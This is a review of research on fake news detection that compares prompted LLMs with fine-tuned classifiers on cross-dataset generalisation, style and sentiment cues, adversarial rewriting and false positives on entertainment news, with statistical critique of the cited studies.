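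Fake news seems easier to detect when it concerns a single well-documented event. On news about the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, Qwen scored 0.86 without examples and 0.92 with six. The paper presents 0.92 as better than DeBERTa's 0.87, but DeBERTa's average over the five training runs was also 0.92.

The health dataset, Infodemic, is a collection of social media posts from 2020 about Covid-19. DeBERTa scored 0.97 on it, but classified a World Health Organization post announcing a database of Covid-19 laws as fake with 99.9% confidence. The researchers suspect that hashtags and emojis caused the error. When they trained DeBERTa on the nine other datasets instead, its score on the Covid-19 posts fell to 0.60, compared with 0.83 for Qwen. Most of DeBERTa's advantage evidently came from training on other posts in the same collection.

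A study of five languages by Maggini and colleagues also includes Covid-19 tweets, which models had to classify as harmful or harmless. In English, the best zero-shot accuracy with a basic prompt was 0.76, lower than the 0.84 that calling every tweet harmless would have scored. However, harmful does not mean false, and short posts about one disease are a narrow sample of health news. Neither dataset tests reports on drug trials or new scientific papers, where the usual fault is exaggeration rather than invention.

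### Testing on a dataset the model has not trained on

A detector's score on a familiar dataset is of limited use to anyone who wants to apply it to tomorrow's news. Dell'Oglio and colleagues therefore also trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other nine. The median score fell from 0.87 to 0.54 for DeBERTa, from 0.81 to 0.51 for BERT, and from 0.77 to 0.52 for a simple word-count model. These drops are larger than the 20-odd points that Janicka and colleagues reported in 2019, in one of the first studies of the problem. *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) argues that labelling articles by publisher makes detectors generalise even less well.

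The choice of training data mattered more than the amount. DeBERTa averaged 0.68 on the other general-topic datasets after training on 500 articles of celebrity gossip, but only 0.47 after training on ISOT's 44,000 articles. The gossip articles were labelled using fact-checks of individual stories, which may explain the higher average, though a single comparison can't prove it.

Two further experiments combined datasets. In one, the researchers trained on 200 items from each of the ten datasets. In the other, they trained on all the items in nine datasets and tested on the tenth.

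| DeBERTa's score on | Trained on that dataset | Trained on 200 items from each of the ten | Trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| PolitiFact | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| ISOT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| FakeVsSatire | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The test items differ somewhat from column to column, but for celebrity gossip, training on 2,000 items, only 200 of them about celebrities, worked far better than training on about 71,000 items with none. Two hundred examples are too few to teach a model much about celebrities, but they may be enough to teach it what this dataset's fake stories look like.

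Zero-shot Qwen, which as far as anyone knows was not trained on any of these datasets, scored higher than the last column on celebrity gossip, PolitiFact and the short statements, but lower on ISOT. Its median score was between 0.75 and 0.77 in all four experiments, and the paper describes the LLMs as robust for this reason. The scores were steady partly because of the design. Qwen didn't use the training data that changed between experiments, so its score could vary only because the test items changed a little. For a kind of news with no labelled examples, prompting Qwen usually worked better than using a classifier trained on something else. However, the material in the datasets dates from 2021 or earlier, and the models' training data may already have included many of the stories.

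MERMAID shows that a trained system can sometimes match a large language model. It contains several specialist networks and a "gate" that selects which of them process each text. When trained on nine full datasets, it scored 0.81 on PolitiFact and 0.83 on Horne, higher than Qwen on both. When trained on only 200 items per dataset, the gate sent almost every text to the same specialist, and the system scored 0.25 on Islamic issues, much worse than guessing.

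Labelled examples in the prompt can also make results worse when they come from a different kind of news. Llama3-8B's median score dropped from 0.75 with examples from the same dataset to about 0.70 with examples from another. Choosing the six examples most similar to each test item helped in many cases. It raised Qwen's score on Islamic issues from 0.87 to 0.97, but lowered Llama3-8B's score on PolitiFact from 0.72 to 0.60.

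Some of the figures in the preprint need checking against the published version in the journal *Information Sciences* before they are used. In its table for the experiment with nine training datasets, the rows for BERT and for logistic regression, a word-count method, are identical on all ten datasets. The rows for another word-count method and a neural network are also identical to each other, and a third row differs from those two in one number. Such different methods are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on every dataset. Qwen's scores for satire and for the Syrian war also appear to be swapped.

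The paper groups datasets by genre, meaning the form of the text, with full articles in one group and datasets that contain posts or short claims in the other. It concludes that classifiers do best when training and test data share a form, and that models trained on articles transfer better than those trained on short texts. Its DeBERTa results only partly support this. Models trained on article datasets averaged 0.57 on other article datasets and 0.53 on the short-text group. But models trained on the short-text group also averaged higher on articles (0.55) than on other datasets in their own group (0.52), which contradicts the first conclusion. All these differences are small compared with the drop in score when a model is tested on a new dataset of either kind.

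### GossipCop headlines and other languages

The Pisa study lacks GossipCop results, but Maggini and colleagues' FakeNewsNet results are mostly that, although their paper doesn't present them that way. Their dataset has 23,196 items, the same number as the full FakeNewsNet release, and about 95% of that release comes from GossipCop. The items average only 16 or 17 tokens (words or parts of words), so the models must have seen headlines without the articles.

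About 74% of the headlines are labelled true, so calling every headline true would give an accuracy of about 0.74. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.945, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, reached 0.893. With a basic zero-shot prompt, Llama's accuracy was 0.33, Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.32 and Mistral-Nemo's was 0.54. The best prompted result, Mistral's 0.68 with step-by-step reasoning, was still lower than the accuracy from calling every headline true.

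An accuracy of 0.32 also implies many false alarms. Even if Qwen2.5-7B missed every fake headline, it must have got more than half of the true ones wrong to score so low.

The results in other languages are a reason for caution about drawing conclusions about celebrity news from this. The Spanish and Portuguese test sets are half true and half fake, so guessing would be right about half the time. With the basic prompt, no model scored above 0.34 in either language, and Mistral's accuracy on the Spanish articles was 0.145. If Mistral had given the opposite answer every time, it would have scored about 0.85. Maggini and colleagues attribute the poor results to the limited world knowledge of small models, but a model without the relevant knowledge would score near 0.50. Reversed labels, or a fault in the program that read the replies, seem likelier.

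The same fault might affect the English headlines. In the Pisa study, Llama3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in this study, scored 0.75 on PolitiFact articles and 0.76 on celebrity gossip. Full articles are easier to classify than headlines, but that would hardly explain a drop to 0.33. The fine-tuned scores are more reliable, because a model trained on reversed labels would learn to predict those labels.

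It is unclear how a model could tell true from false celebrity stories 94.5% of the time from their headlines alone. Maggini and colleagues suggest that models like Llama do well at fake news because the task draws on knowledge of the world. That is possible here, since many of these rumours were widely reported. But fine-tuning also lets a model learn which celebrities and phrases tend to go with each label, as Zhou and colleagues found with much simpler models. A test on new headlines from another source would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

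### Hyperpartisan news

The same study has more convincing results for hyperpartisan news, which covers real events in a misleading and strongly one-sided way. The models had to judge whether an article was extremely slanted. On a set of full articles that three people had each read and labelled, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 0.78 with a basic prompt and 0.81 with a codebook, a written list of criteria for each label. Fine-tuning the same model on the 645 training articles gave only 0.68, while RoBERTa-large reached 0.87 after fine-tuning.

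Prompting came close to the best trained classifier on a task where most of the evidence is in the wording. A reader can often see that an article is slanted without knowing whether its claims are true. However, a detector that treats slant as falsehood will flag accurate opinion pieces.

Results were much worse for judging whether a text leans left, right or centre. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of about 0.43 on two such datasets with a basic prompt, where random guessing among three labels would get about 0.33. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.76 and 0.79. The codebook made the prompted results worse on this task. Maggini and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the subjectivity of the task and to political context that a list of rules can't supply.

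### Judging the text and ignoring the facts

The LLMs in both of these studies were fairly small. In *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025) used four larger ones: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-70B and Mistral Large 2. The researchers wanted to know whether fake news can be identified by its language alone, so they told the models to ignore anything they knew about the events and to consider only features of the text, such as its coherence, its use of sources and any sensationalist language.

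The test set had 92 true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 fake ones found through fact-checking sites. The models correctly identified between 94.6% and 100% of the fake articles, but only Llama recognised more than 90% of the true ones. The others achieved their high recall partly by labelling too many articles as fake, which the results for fake articles alone don't show.

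The paper nevertheless describes its results as consistently low. This probably refers to the harder tasks in the same experiments, since it can't refer to recall on the fakes. The models also had to say whether an article was partly or entirely false and to mark the false passages. Marking counted as correct only if the marked words largely matched those a human had chosen. Nearly half of the fake articles (45 of 92) were only partly false. The usual benchmarks would give a model full credit for labeling such an article "fake" even if it couldn't identify which sentence was wrong.

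The high recall does not prove that language alone is enough, for two reasons. The true articles came from a few reputable outlets and the fakes from elsewhere, so professional style could separate many of them, much as in ISOT. It is also doubtful that a model can ignore what it learned in training when instructed to. Gambarra and colleagues tried their instruction on three true and three fake articles and read the explanations for signs of fact-checking, but an explanation may leave out knowledge that influenced the verdict.

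### What has changed since 2023

Results were already mixed in 2023. Early tests of ChatGPT, such as the one by Hu and colleagues on GossipCop, suggested that LLMs were clearly worse at detecting fake news than small trained classifiers. But Pelrine and colleagues reported that year in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* that GPT-4 could outperform earlier methods in several settings.

By the time of the Pisa study, an open model with its reasoning switched off could roughly match a fine-tuned classifier on several datasets. The newer of the study's three LLMs also came closer to DeBERTa. When prompted without examples, Zephyr-7B-beta, from 2023, trailed it by an average of 18 points, Llama3-8B by 12 and Qwen3-32B, from 2025, by 10. The newer models were also larger, so this comparison can't show whether age or size matters more.

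Researchers have also become more interested in how classifiers perform on data from outside the training dataset. The ranking reverses on such data, and the classifiers that looked best in 2023 often lose the most accuracy.

None of the three studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are not a limit on what an LLM can do now. A stronger model with reasoning switched on would probably do better on PolitiFact and celebrity gossip, where knowing about the people and events helps. Correctly pointing out that the satire is untrue would not get it a high score on FakeVsSatire. For the Syrian war reports, it would still need information from outside the text, either from memory or from a search.

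## Writing style as a stand-in for truth

A detector that can't check a story can still classify it by its writing style. An article's tone doesn't make it true or false, but this approach often works because careful newsrooms and careless websites tend to write differently.

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested how well writing style alone can identify such news. They used 1,627 articles that nine American publishers had shared on Facebook over seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan on the left and three were hyperpartisan on the right. BuzzFeed journalists had checked the articles claim by claim, and those they rated mostly false or a mixture of true and false counted as fake.

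Potthast and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as common function words, short sequences of letters, readability scores, paragraph length and the share of words inside quotation marks. They tested it on articles from publishers that were not in the training data. It separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for labelling every article hyperpartisan. Hyperpartisan articles from the left and the right were also similar in style. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as hyperpartisan.

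The best F1 score for identifying fake articles was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 obtained by labelling every article fake. This test included only the hyperpartisan publishers, because the mainstream ones had published no mostly false articles and only eight that mixed true and false content. The type of publisher therefore no longer revealed an article's label.

If the test had included all nine publishers, style would have looked much more useful. Of the 299 fake articles, 291 came from hyperpartisan publishers, so a detector that recognised hyperpartisan writing perfectly would catch 97% of the fakes. But it would also flag the 458 accurate articles from the same publishers, and only 39% of its warnings would be correct. Style predicts the label here only because it reveals the kind of publisher, much as the Reuters house style does in ISOT.

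### Making a cue point the wrong way

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors rely on four such cues: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely tokens. Stock phrases lower the number, and unusual names or odd wording raise it. Wan and colleagues calculated it with GPT-2, an early language model, and divided each dataset into a more predictable half and a less predictable half.

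The test has four steps:

1. An automatic classifier gives each article a value for the cue, such as positive or negative. For sentiment, neutral articles drop out.
2. The detector trains on articles in which the cue matches the label. For example, all the fake ones might be negative and all the real ones positive.
3. It then takes a test in which the pairing is reversed.
4. For comparison, another copy of the detector trains on a random sample of the same size.

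A detector that ignores the cue should do about equally well after either kind of training, while one that relies on it completely would get every test article wrong. These are the results on GossipCop, as percentages of articles classified correctly:

| Cue | Test articles | DeBERTa, random training | DeBERTa, misleading training | BERT, random training | BERT, misleading training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
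| Sentiment | 21 | 47.6 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Style | 40 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 |
| Topic | 34 | 88.2 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 50.0 |
| Perplexity | 43 | 79.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 | 34.9 |

With perplexity as the cue, DeBERTa went from 34 correct answers to 11, a drop too large to be due to chance. With sentiment as the cue, it appeared to improve, but only by two articles. BERT fell from 15 correct answers to 6 on the same 21 articles, so DeBERTa's result is not evidence that sentiment is harmless on GossipCop. All these figures are the best of five runs, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

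The comparison with random training is essential because the test articles can be difficult for other reasons. Mistral, an LLM that Wan and colleagues only prompted, had no training examples to mislead it, yet it got only 4 of the 43 articles in the perplexity test right. Perhaps most of those articles share one label and Mistral tends to give the other.

The misleading training sets also link the cue to the label perfectly, which ordinary datasets don't. The experiment therefore shows what a detector can learn from a cue, not how much it normally relies on one. Wan and colleagues left BERT and DeBERTa unchanged and trained only a small network on top of them, so fully fine-tuned versions might behave differently.

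In ordinary data, how well a cue such as negative tone predicts fake news can depend on the kind of news. In the study's samples, 109 of 121 negative political articles from PolitiFact are fake, compared with only 79 of 180 negative celebrity stories from GossipCop. A detector that learned from political news to label negative articles as fake would do slightly worse than guessing on the negative celebrity stories.

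### Robustness close to chance

In another set of tests, Wan and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the articles to add a cue, such as a positive or negative mood, a formal or informal tone, or simple or complex words. They again paired the cue with the label in training and reversed the pairing in the test. The table gives average accuracy in percent across 16 datasets. "General" refers to three kinds of rewriting with no particular mood or tone.

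| Detector | Original articles | General | Sentiment | Tone | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |

The rewriting itself did little harm, since the detectors' scores barely changed when the cue had no link to the label. DeBERTa's 6% accuracy means that it had learned a rule about vocabulary very well. Training on the emotional versions also improved its accuracy on a separate sentiment task by up to 26.7%, although it had never received sentiment labels.

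Wan and colleagues also asked the LLM to write as a young or old person, or as a man or woman. Three experts could not tell these versions apart. The trained detectors lost only a few points because, without a recognisable cue, they had little to learn.

The paper concludes that prompted LLMs are robust, but the evidence for this is weak. The LLMs were never given the misleading training articles, so those articles could not have affected their answers. In most of the datasets, half the articles are fake, so random guessing would score about 50% no matter how the news was rewritten. Mistral started only four points above that, so its score had little room to fall.

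Llama 3's scores also fell much more on some datasets than its overall average suggests. On the six datasets where it originally scored above 70%, its average fell from 75% to 57% after the sentiment rewriting. On the three where it had done worst, its average rose from 37% to 48%, which made the overall drop smaller.

Another problem is that the scores average both directions of each cue. A model that tends to call informal articles fake might score 70% when the fakes are informal and 40% when the real articles are, but the average of 55% would not show this tendency. Both LLMs were also small, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters.

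### When prompted models lost more

An earlier study found prompted LLMs more vulnerable than trained detectors on both parts of FakeNewsNet. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) trained detectors on ordinary articles and tested them on machine-rewritten ones, in which the real news read like tabloid stories and the fake news like mainstream reporting.

On GossipCop, the ten trained detectors lost between 3 and 6 points of F1, while three prompted LLMs lost between 9 and 28. On PolitiFact, the trained detectors lost 9 to 15 points and the LLMs lost 21 to 30. The paper's best-known result, a drop of up to 38 points, comes from prompting LLaMA2-13B on a third dataset, LUN, which counts satire, hoaxes and propaganda as fake. Some trained detectors also lost about 30 points on LUN.

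With the new style, GPT-3.5's F1 on GossipCop fell from 0.56 to 0.40. Half of the test articles were fake, so guessing would have scored about 0.50, and the change in style was evidently pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues restyled both real and fake articles in the way most likely to fool a reader who trusts newspapers and distrusts tabloids. An LLM may well have learned the same bias from its training data. This test would reveal that bias, but averaging over both directions of style change, as Wan and colleagues did, would hide it. The trained detectors did better in the earlier study because they had learned from ordinary articles rather than deliberately misleading ones.

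### Changing a story's tone

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, instructed an LLM to make real articles more negative in tone and fake ones more positive without changing the facts. The F1 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell by 22 points on PolitiFact and 16 on GossipCop. The F1 of Llama-3.1-8B, which they only prompted, fell by 5 and 4 points. But Llama's F1 on GossipCop was just 0.54 before the attack, so again the score had little room to fall.

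The study also reports how many individual verdicts changed, which makes it possible to calculate Llama's error rates on GossipCop. The test set has 792 real and 792 fake articles.

| Version of the articles | Real articles called fake | Fake articles caught | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% | 0.54 |
| Positive | 51% | 55% | 0.52 |
| Negative | 54% | 64% | 0.54 |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% | 0.49 |

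Making the articles' tone negative changed 632 of Llama's 1,584 verdicts but left macro-F1 almost unchanged. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 54%, while Llama also caught more of the fake articles. These changes offset each other in macro-F1, so the score alone does not show the effect of tone.

An LLM wrote all three altered versions, so machine rewriting alone can't explain why models labeled the emotional ones "fake" so much more often than the neutral ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that models associate a neutral tone with legitimate news agencies. That would make false reports in a neutral tone hard to catch, as with the Syrian war reports in the Pisa study.

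Some of the new "fake" verdicts may have been justified, however, because rewriting can make a real article partly false. An expert compared 30 of the rewritten PolitiFact articles with the originals. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the LLM had altered quotations.

Neutral rewriting did not reduce false positives on GossipCop either. Llama stopped flagging 78 real articles after they were rewritten, but began flagging 81 others. This fits Lai's view that the earlier evidence on style was insufficient to explain false positives on entertainment news. Lai tested the question directly by rewriting such articles as hard news.

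### Machine-written news

LLM-generated text has its own style, and a detector can learn to treat that style as a sign of falsehood too. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on human-written real news and on fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. On GossipCop, the detectors caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones.

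The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real GossipCop articles. The detectors had recognised 80% to 93% of the human-written real articles as real, but only 24% to 58% of the paraphrases. Two of the researchers compared a sample of the paraphrases with the originals and rated the two versions about equally readable and credible.

The training data explains much of this. Every machine-written article in it was fake, so the detectors learned to treat machine-written text as fake. They could have flagged an accurate story because its publisher had used a chatbot to polish it.

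*Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) seems to point the other way. It cites several studies in which AI-generated fake news was much harder to detect than human-written misinformation, especially when a model had rewritten existing text to make it more fluent and credible. It adds that the difficulty varies a lot between subjects. These findings can both be right, because Su and colleagues trained their detectors on thousands of ChatGPT's fakes, while a detector trained only on human writing may treat fluent prose as a sign of a professional newsroom.

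Paraphrasing both real and fake news without trying to fool anyone has a smaller effect. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 detectors on Covid-19 items that three different language models had paraphrased. Every detector did best on the human-written versions, but the drops in performance were modest. BERT's F1 fell from 0.93 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the paraphrasing model.

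Paraphrasing LIAR's political statements did not consistently help or hurt the detectors. They had to choose among PolitiFact's six grades and had F1 scores below 0.3 even on the original statements, so this is poor evidence that paraphrasing is harmless. Das and Dodge found that some paraphrases changed the sentiment of the original even though they scored high on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. They offer this as a possible reason for the detectors' mistakes.

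### Training on rewritten text

If a detector learns that style goes with the label, an obvious remedy is to show it the same story in several styles with the same label each time. Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog on this principle. It reads each training article together with one version in a sober style and one in a sensational style, and training penalises it for changing its verdict. The penalty is

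*L*(style) = ½ × [ KL(*y*₁, *y*) + KL(*y*₂, *y*) ],

where *y* is the prediction for the original article and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the predictions for the two rewritten versions. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The training also includes the usual penalty for wrong labels, since a detector that called everything real would be perfectly consistent. A third component teaches the detector reasons why an article might be fake, but removing it made little difference.

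On the restyled articles, SheepDog raised RoBERTa's F1 from 0.71 to 0.74 on GossipCop, from 0.76 to 0.81 on PolitiFact and from 0.52 to 0.86 on LUN. It also did at least as well as RoBERTa on the original articles.

Su and colleagues used a similar remedy for the bias against machine-written text. They added ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news to the training data, so that the machine-written articles in it were no longer all fake. The detectors then correctly classified 89% to 95% of the paraphrased real articles from GossipCop as real. They also detected 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes, perhaps because they had to use features other than ChatGPT's style.

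Wan and colleagues instead rewrote every training and test article before passing it to the detector. Paraphrasing raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 6% to 57% in the word-choice test. For sentiment, summarising each article worked best, but it raised DeBERTa's accuracy only from 19% to 45%, still below chance. When there was no recognisable cue to remove, as with the author's age or gender, rewriting lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

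A detector protected against one cue may still be misled by another. SheepDog was trained to ignore writing style, but when Tahmasebi and colleagues gave it neutral versions of the GossipCop articles, it classified 93% of the real ones as fake. Their own system, AdSent, rewrites each article to be neutral before classifying it, and reached an F1 of 0.78 on the neutral GossipCop articles, compared with SheepDog's 0.40. But AdSent was trained on neutral articles and uses Llama-3.1-8B, a far larger model than SheepDog's RoBERTa, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the method.

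A system like AdSent also classifies the rewritten article, including any mistake the rewriting introduced. A neutral version still contains the same celebrity names, which a detector can continue to link to GossipCop's labels.

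## Genuine entertainment news labelled as fake

A detector can score well overall even if most of its false alarms concern one kind of journalism. In May 2026, Lai published a test of whether this happens to entertainment news with four models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 labelled genuine entertainment stories fake about twice as often as genuine hard news. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled almost none of the articles fake.

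False alarms can do harm even if no platform acts on them. According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), LLM fact-checks significantly change people's trust in news even when the checks are wrong or inconclusive.

### Two kinds of news from one dataset

Lai took both the entertainment and the hard news articles from GossipCop, because if celebrity articles had come from one dataset and political articles from another, any difference in the results might have come from the articles' age, length or labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted the articles into hard news, entertainment gossip, opinion and promotional material, and Lai kept the first two. The main comparison uses only articles that GossipCop labels real, 1,421 of them entertainment and 379 hard news, so every "fake" verdict counts as a false positive. All four models got the same neutral prompt and only the article's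 text.

| Model | Entertainment called fake | Hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% (249 articles) | 7.4% (28) | 10.1 | 6.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% (297) | 12.1% (46) | 8.8 | 4.9 to 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% (21) | 1.3% (5) | 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% (14) | 0.8% (3) | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 |

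The counts for Claude and Gemini follow from Lai's percentages.

To check whether chance could explain the gaps, Lai used a two-proportion z-test. For DeepSeek, the test starts by supposing that the model flags both kinds of news equally often. The best estimate of that shared rate is the rate over all 1,800 articles:

*p* = (249 + 28) / (1,421 + 379) = 277 / 1,800 = 0.154

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between two samples of these sizes:

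SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/1,421 + 1/379) ] = 0.02086

The observed difference is 0.1752 − 0.0739 = 0.1013, which gives

*z* = 0.1013 / 0.02086 = 4.86.

Chance would produce a difference of nearly five standard errors, in either direction, about once in a million tries. For GPT-5.2, *z* is 3.86, which chance would produce about once in 9,000 tries. The calculation assumes that GossipCop's labels are correct and the articles are independent, although several may be about the same couple, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap.

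Lai concludes that Claude and Gemini show no comparable asymmetry. In percentage points this was almost inevitable, because a model that flags 1.5% of entertainment articles can't have a ten-point gap. The ratios are less clear. DeepSeek flagged entertainment 2.4 times as often as hard news, and GPT-5.2 1.7 times as often. Claude's ratio is 1.1, but it depends on only five hard-news articles, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3, so these data can't rule out that Claude has the same relative bias as DeepSeek. For a publisher, the small absolute number matters more than the ratio.

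DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 also tended to flag the same stories. They shared 135 false positives, whereas two models that flagged 249 and 297 of the 1,421 articles independently would share about 52. Something about certain articles evidently leads both models to label them fake.

### What counts as hard news?

The terms "hard news" and "soft news" come from newsrooms. For *Making News by Doing Work*, Tuchman (1973) spent more than two years observing a television station and a daily newspaper. The journalists there said that hard news concerns important matters and soft news interesting ones. One editor's examples of hard news included a murder, a bank hold-up and a governor's message to the legislature. Soft news included an item about a bus driver who wished every passenger good morning.

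The journalists found the distinction hard to define and applied it inconsistently. The station ran some events as features that its main competitor ran as hard news, and vice versa. Tuchman concluded that the labels had more to do with organising work than with subject matter. A story about a fire has to run the same day, while the one about the bus driver can wait until there is room.

Later researchers have not settled on a definition either. Lehman-Wilzig and Seletzky (2010), in *Hard news, soft news, 'general' news*, questioned 32 Israeli journalists and editors and argued for a middle category. They ask where to put a report that the US president hates broccoli if it also includes expert advice on eating vegetables. Reinemann, Stanyer and colleagues (2011), in *Hard and soft news*, reviewed 24 studies and proposed a scale based on an article's topic, focus and style. Topic counts most,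 so a report on a politically relevant event is always harder news than a report on an irrelevant one, however soberly the second is written.

By that standard, much of Lai's hard news looks soft. Lai's examples are the story about the Oscars envelopes, "Toxicology Report Reveals High Fentanyl Concentration in Prince's Body" and "Rose McGowan Faces Felony Arrest Warrant for Controlled Substance". Reinemann and colleagues note that researchers usually count news about celebrities and crime as soft, although the journalists in Tuchman's study classed murders and robberies as hard news.

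The comparison is therefore mostly between celebrity news about official procedures and celebrity news about private lives. Lai acknowledges that the hard-news group is not a representative sample of institutional journalism. The gap between gossip and, say, budget reporting could be larger or smaller than ten points.

Another problem is how DeepSeek sorted the articles. Its instructions defined hard news mainly by a factual, neutral tone, and entertainment gossip by an exaggerated, emotional tone and a focus on celebrities. DeepSeek may therefore have put articles whose wording already looked unreliable in the gossip group, and then called more of them fake in the main experiment.

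Two people checked a sample of 400 of DeepSeek's genre labels, using instructions that put more weight on topic. Their agreed labels matched DeepSeek's for 372 articles (93%), so the emphasis on tone may have made little difference. But the sample covered all four genres and half of its articles were fake, and the overall match rate can be high even when many labels in a small group are wrong. If DeepSeek had labelled 5% of the entertainment stories as hard news, those stories would make up about a fifth of the hard-news group.

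Random errors of this kind would shrink the gap by making the two groups more alike. But DeepSeek's errors may not have been random. It could have been more likely to classify a gossip story as hard news if it judged the story credible, which would have widened its own gap. GPT-5.2 was not used for the sorting and had a gap nearly as large, so this bias is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### The missing recall figures

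Claude and Gemini's low false-positive rates don't establish that they are good detectors, because a program that called every article real would have no false positives. Judging a detector also requires its recall, the share of fakes it catches, which Lai reports only for DeepSeek. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles and wrongly flagged more than a sixth of the genuine ones. Claude would be a far better detector than DeepSeek if it caught 80% of the same fakes, but if it caught only 5%, its low false-positive rate would just reflect how rarely it answers "fake".

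Another test provides some reassuring evidence that Gemini 3 Flash labels articles as fake quite readily. *Many Ways to Be Fake* took claims from the fact-checking site Snopes and used LLMs to write false articles in several ways, from inventing a whole story to slightly distorting a true one. With its reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3 Flash flagged between 49% and 93% of these articles, depending on the method. GPT-4o, from 2024, flagged between 1% and 29%.

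The model may be less willing to label articles as fake on GossipCop. The test used machine-written articles, whereas GossipCop's fakes are rumours that real publications ran, some of them perhaps partly true. The test also used a different prompt. It included no genuine articles, so it could not measure false alarms, and it did not include Claude.

How often a model judges texts to be true can also vary a good deal with the material and the instructions. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on five datasets of messages, supplying them with different theories of deception. The combination of theory and dataset affected how often the models answered "truthful" more than it affected their accuracy. With truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest, the models called more messages truthful whether or not they were. With a theory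 about verifiable details, supplied through retrieval, they answered "truthful" less often on four of the five datasets. The messages were not news articles, but the results show that a low rate of "fake" verdicts can come from a general tendency to answer "true".

Lai also cites the models' credibility scores to support the main result. GPT-5.2 gave entertainment an average of 0.785 and hard news 0.848, while DeepSeek gave 0.940 and 0.951. DeepSeek's figures are odd because it called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake. Even if it gave all the others a perfect 1.0, the ones it called fake must have averaged at least 0.65 for the overall average to reach 0.940. Perhaps DeepSeek often used the score to express confidence in its own verdict. If so, the small difference between its two averages is weak evidence of which kind of news it rates as more credible.

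### Rewriting gossip as hard news

Tone is an obvious possible cause of these errors, since writing style influences many detectors. To test this, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the genuine entertainment articles as conventional hard news, changing the facts as little as possible. All four models then judged both versions.

| Model | Originals called fake | Rewrites called fake | Changed from fake to real | Changed from real to fake |
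|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of false positives didn't fall for any model. GPT-5.2 labelled both versions of a report about legal filings involving the Kardashian family as fake. Lai concludes that a gossipy style alone doesn't explain the false positives, but says it may contribute slightly.

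The experiment is too small to show much more than that. If tone accounted for DeepSeek's entire gap, rewriting would lower its false-positive rate from 17.5% to 7.4%, its rate on hard news. Among 50 articles, that would typically be a drop from about nine false positives to four, which chance could easily hide. DeepSeek flagged only five of the originals to begin with. GPT-5.2's increase is also weak evidence. Seven of its nine changed verdicts went from real to fake, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

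Besides changing the tone, the rewriting shortened the articles from an average of 231 words to 139 and removed about half the names of people, places and organisations. A model that had recognised a story from those names might no longer do so, and a shorter report contains fewer of the details that can make it convincing. Either effect could have cancelled out some benefit from the more sober style. Lai checked ten of the rewrites by hand and judged that nine kept the key facts.

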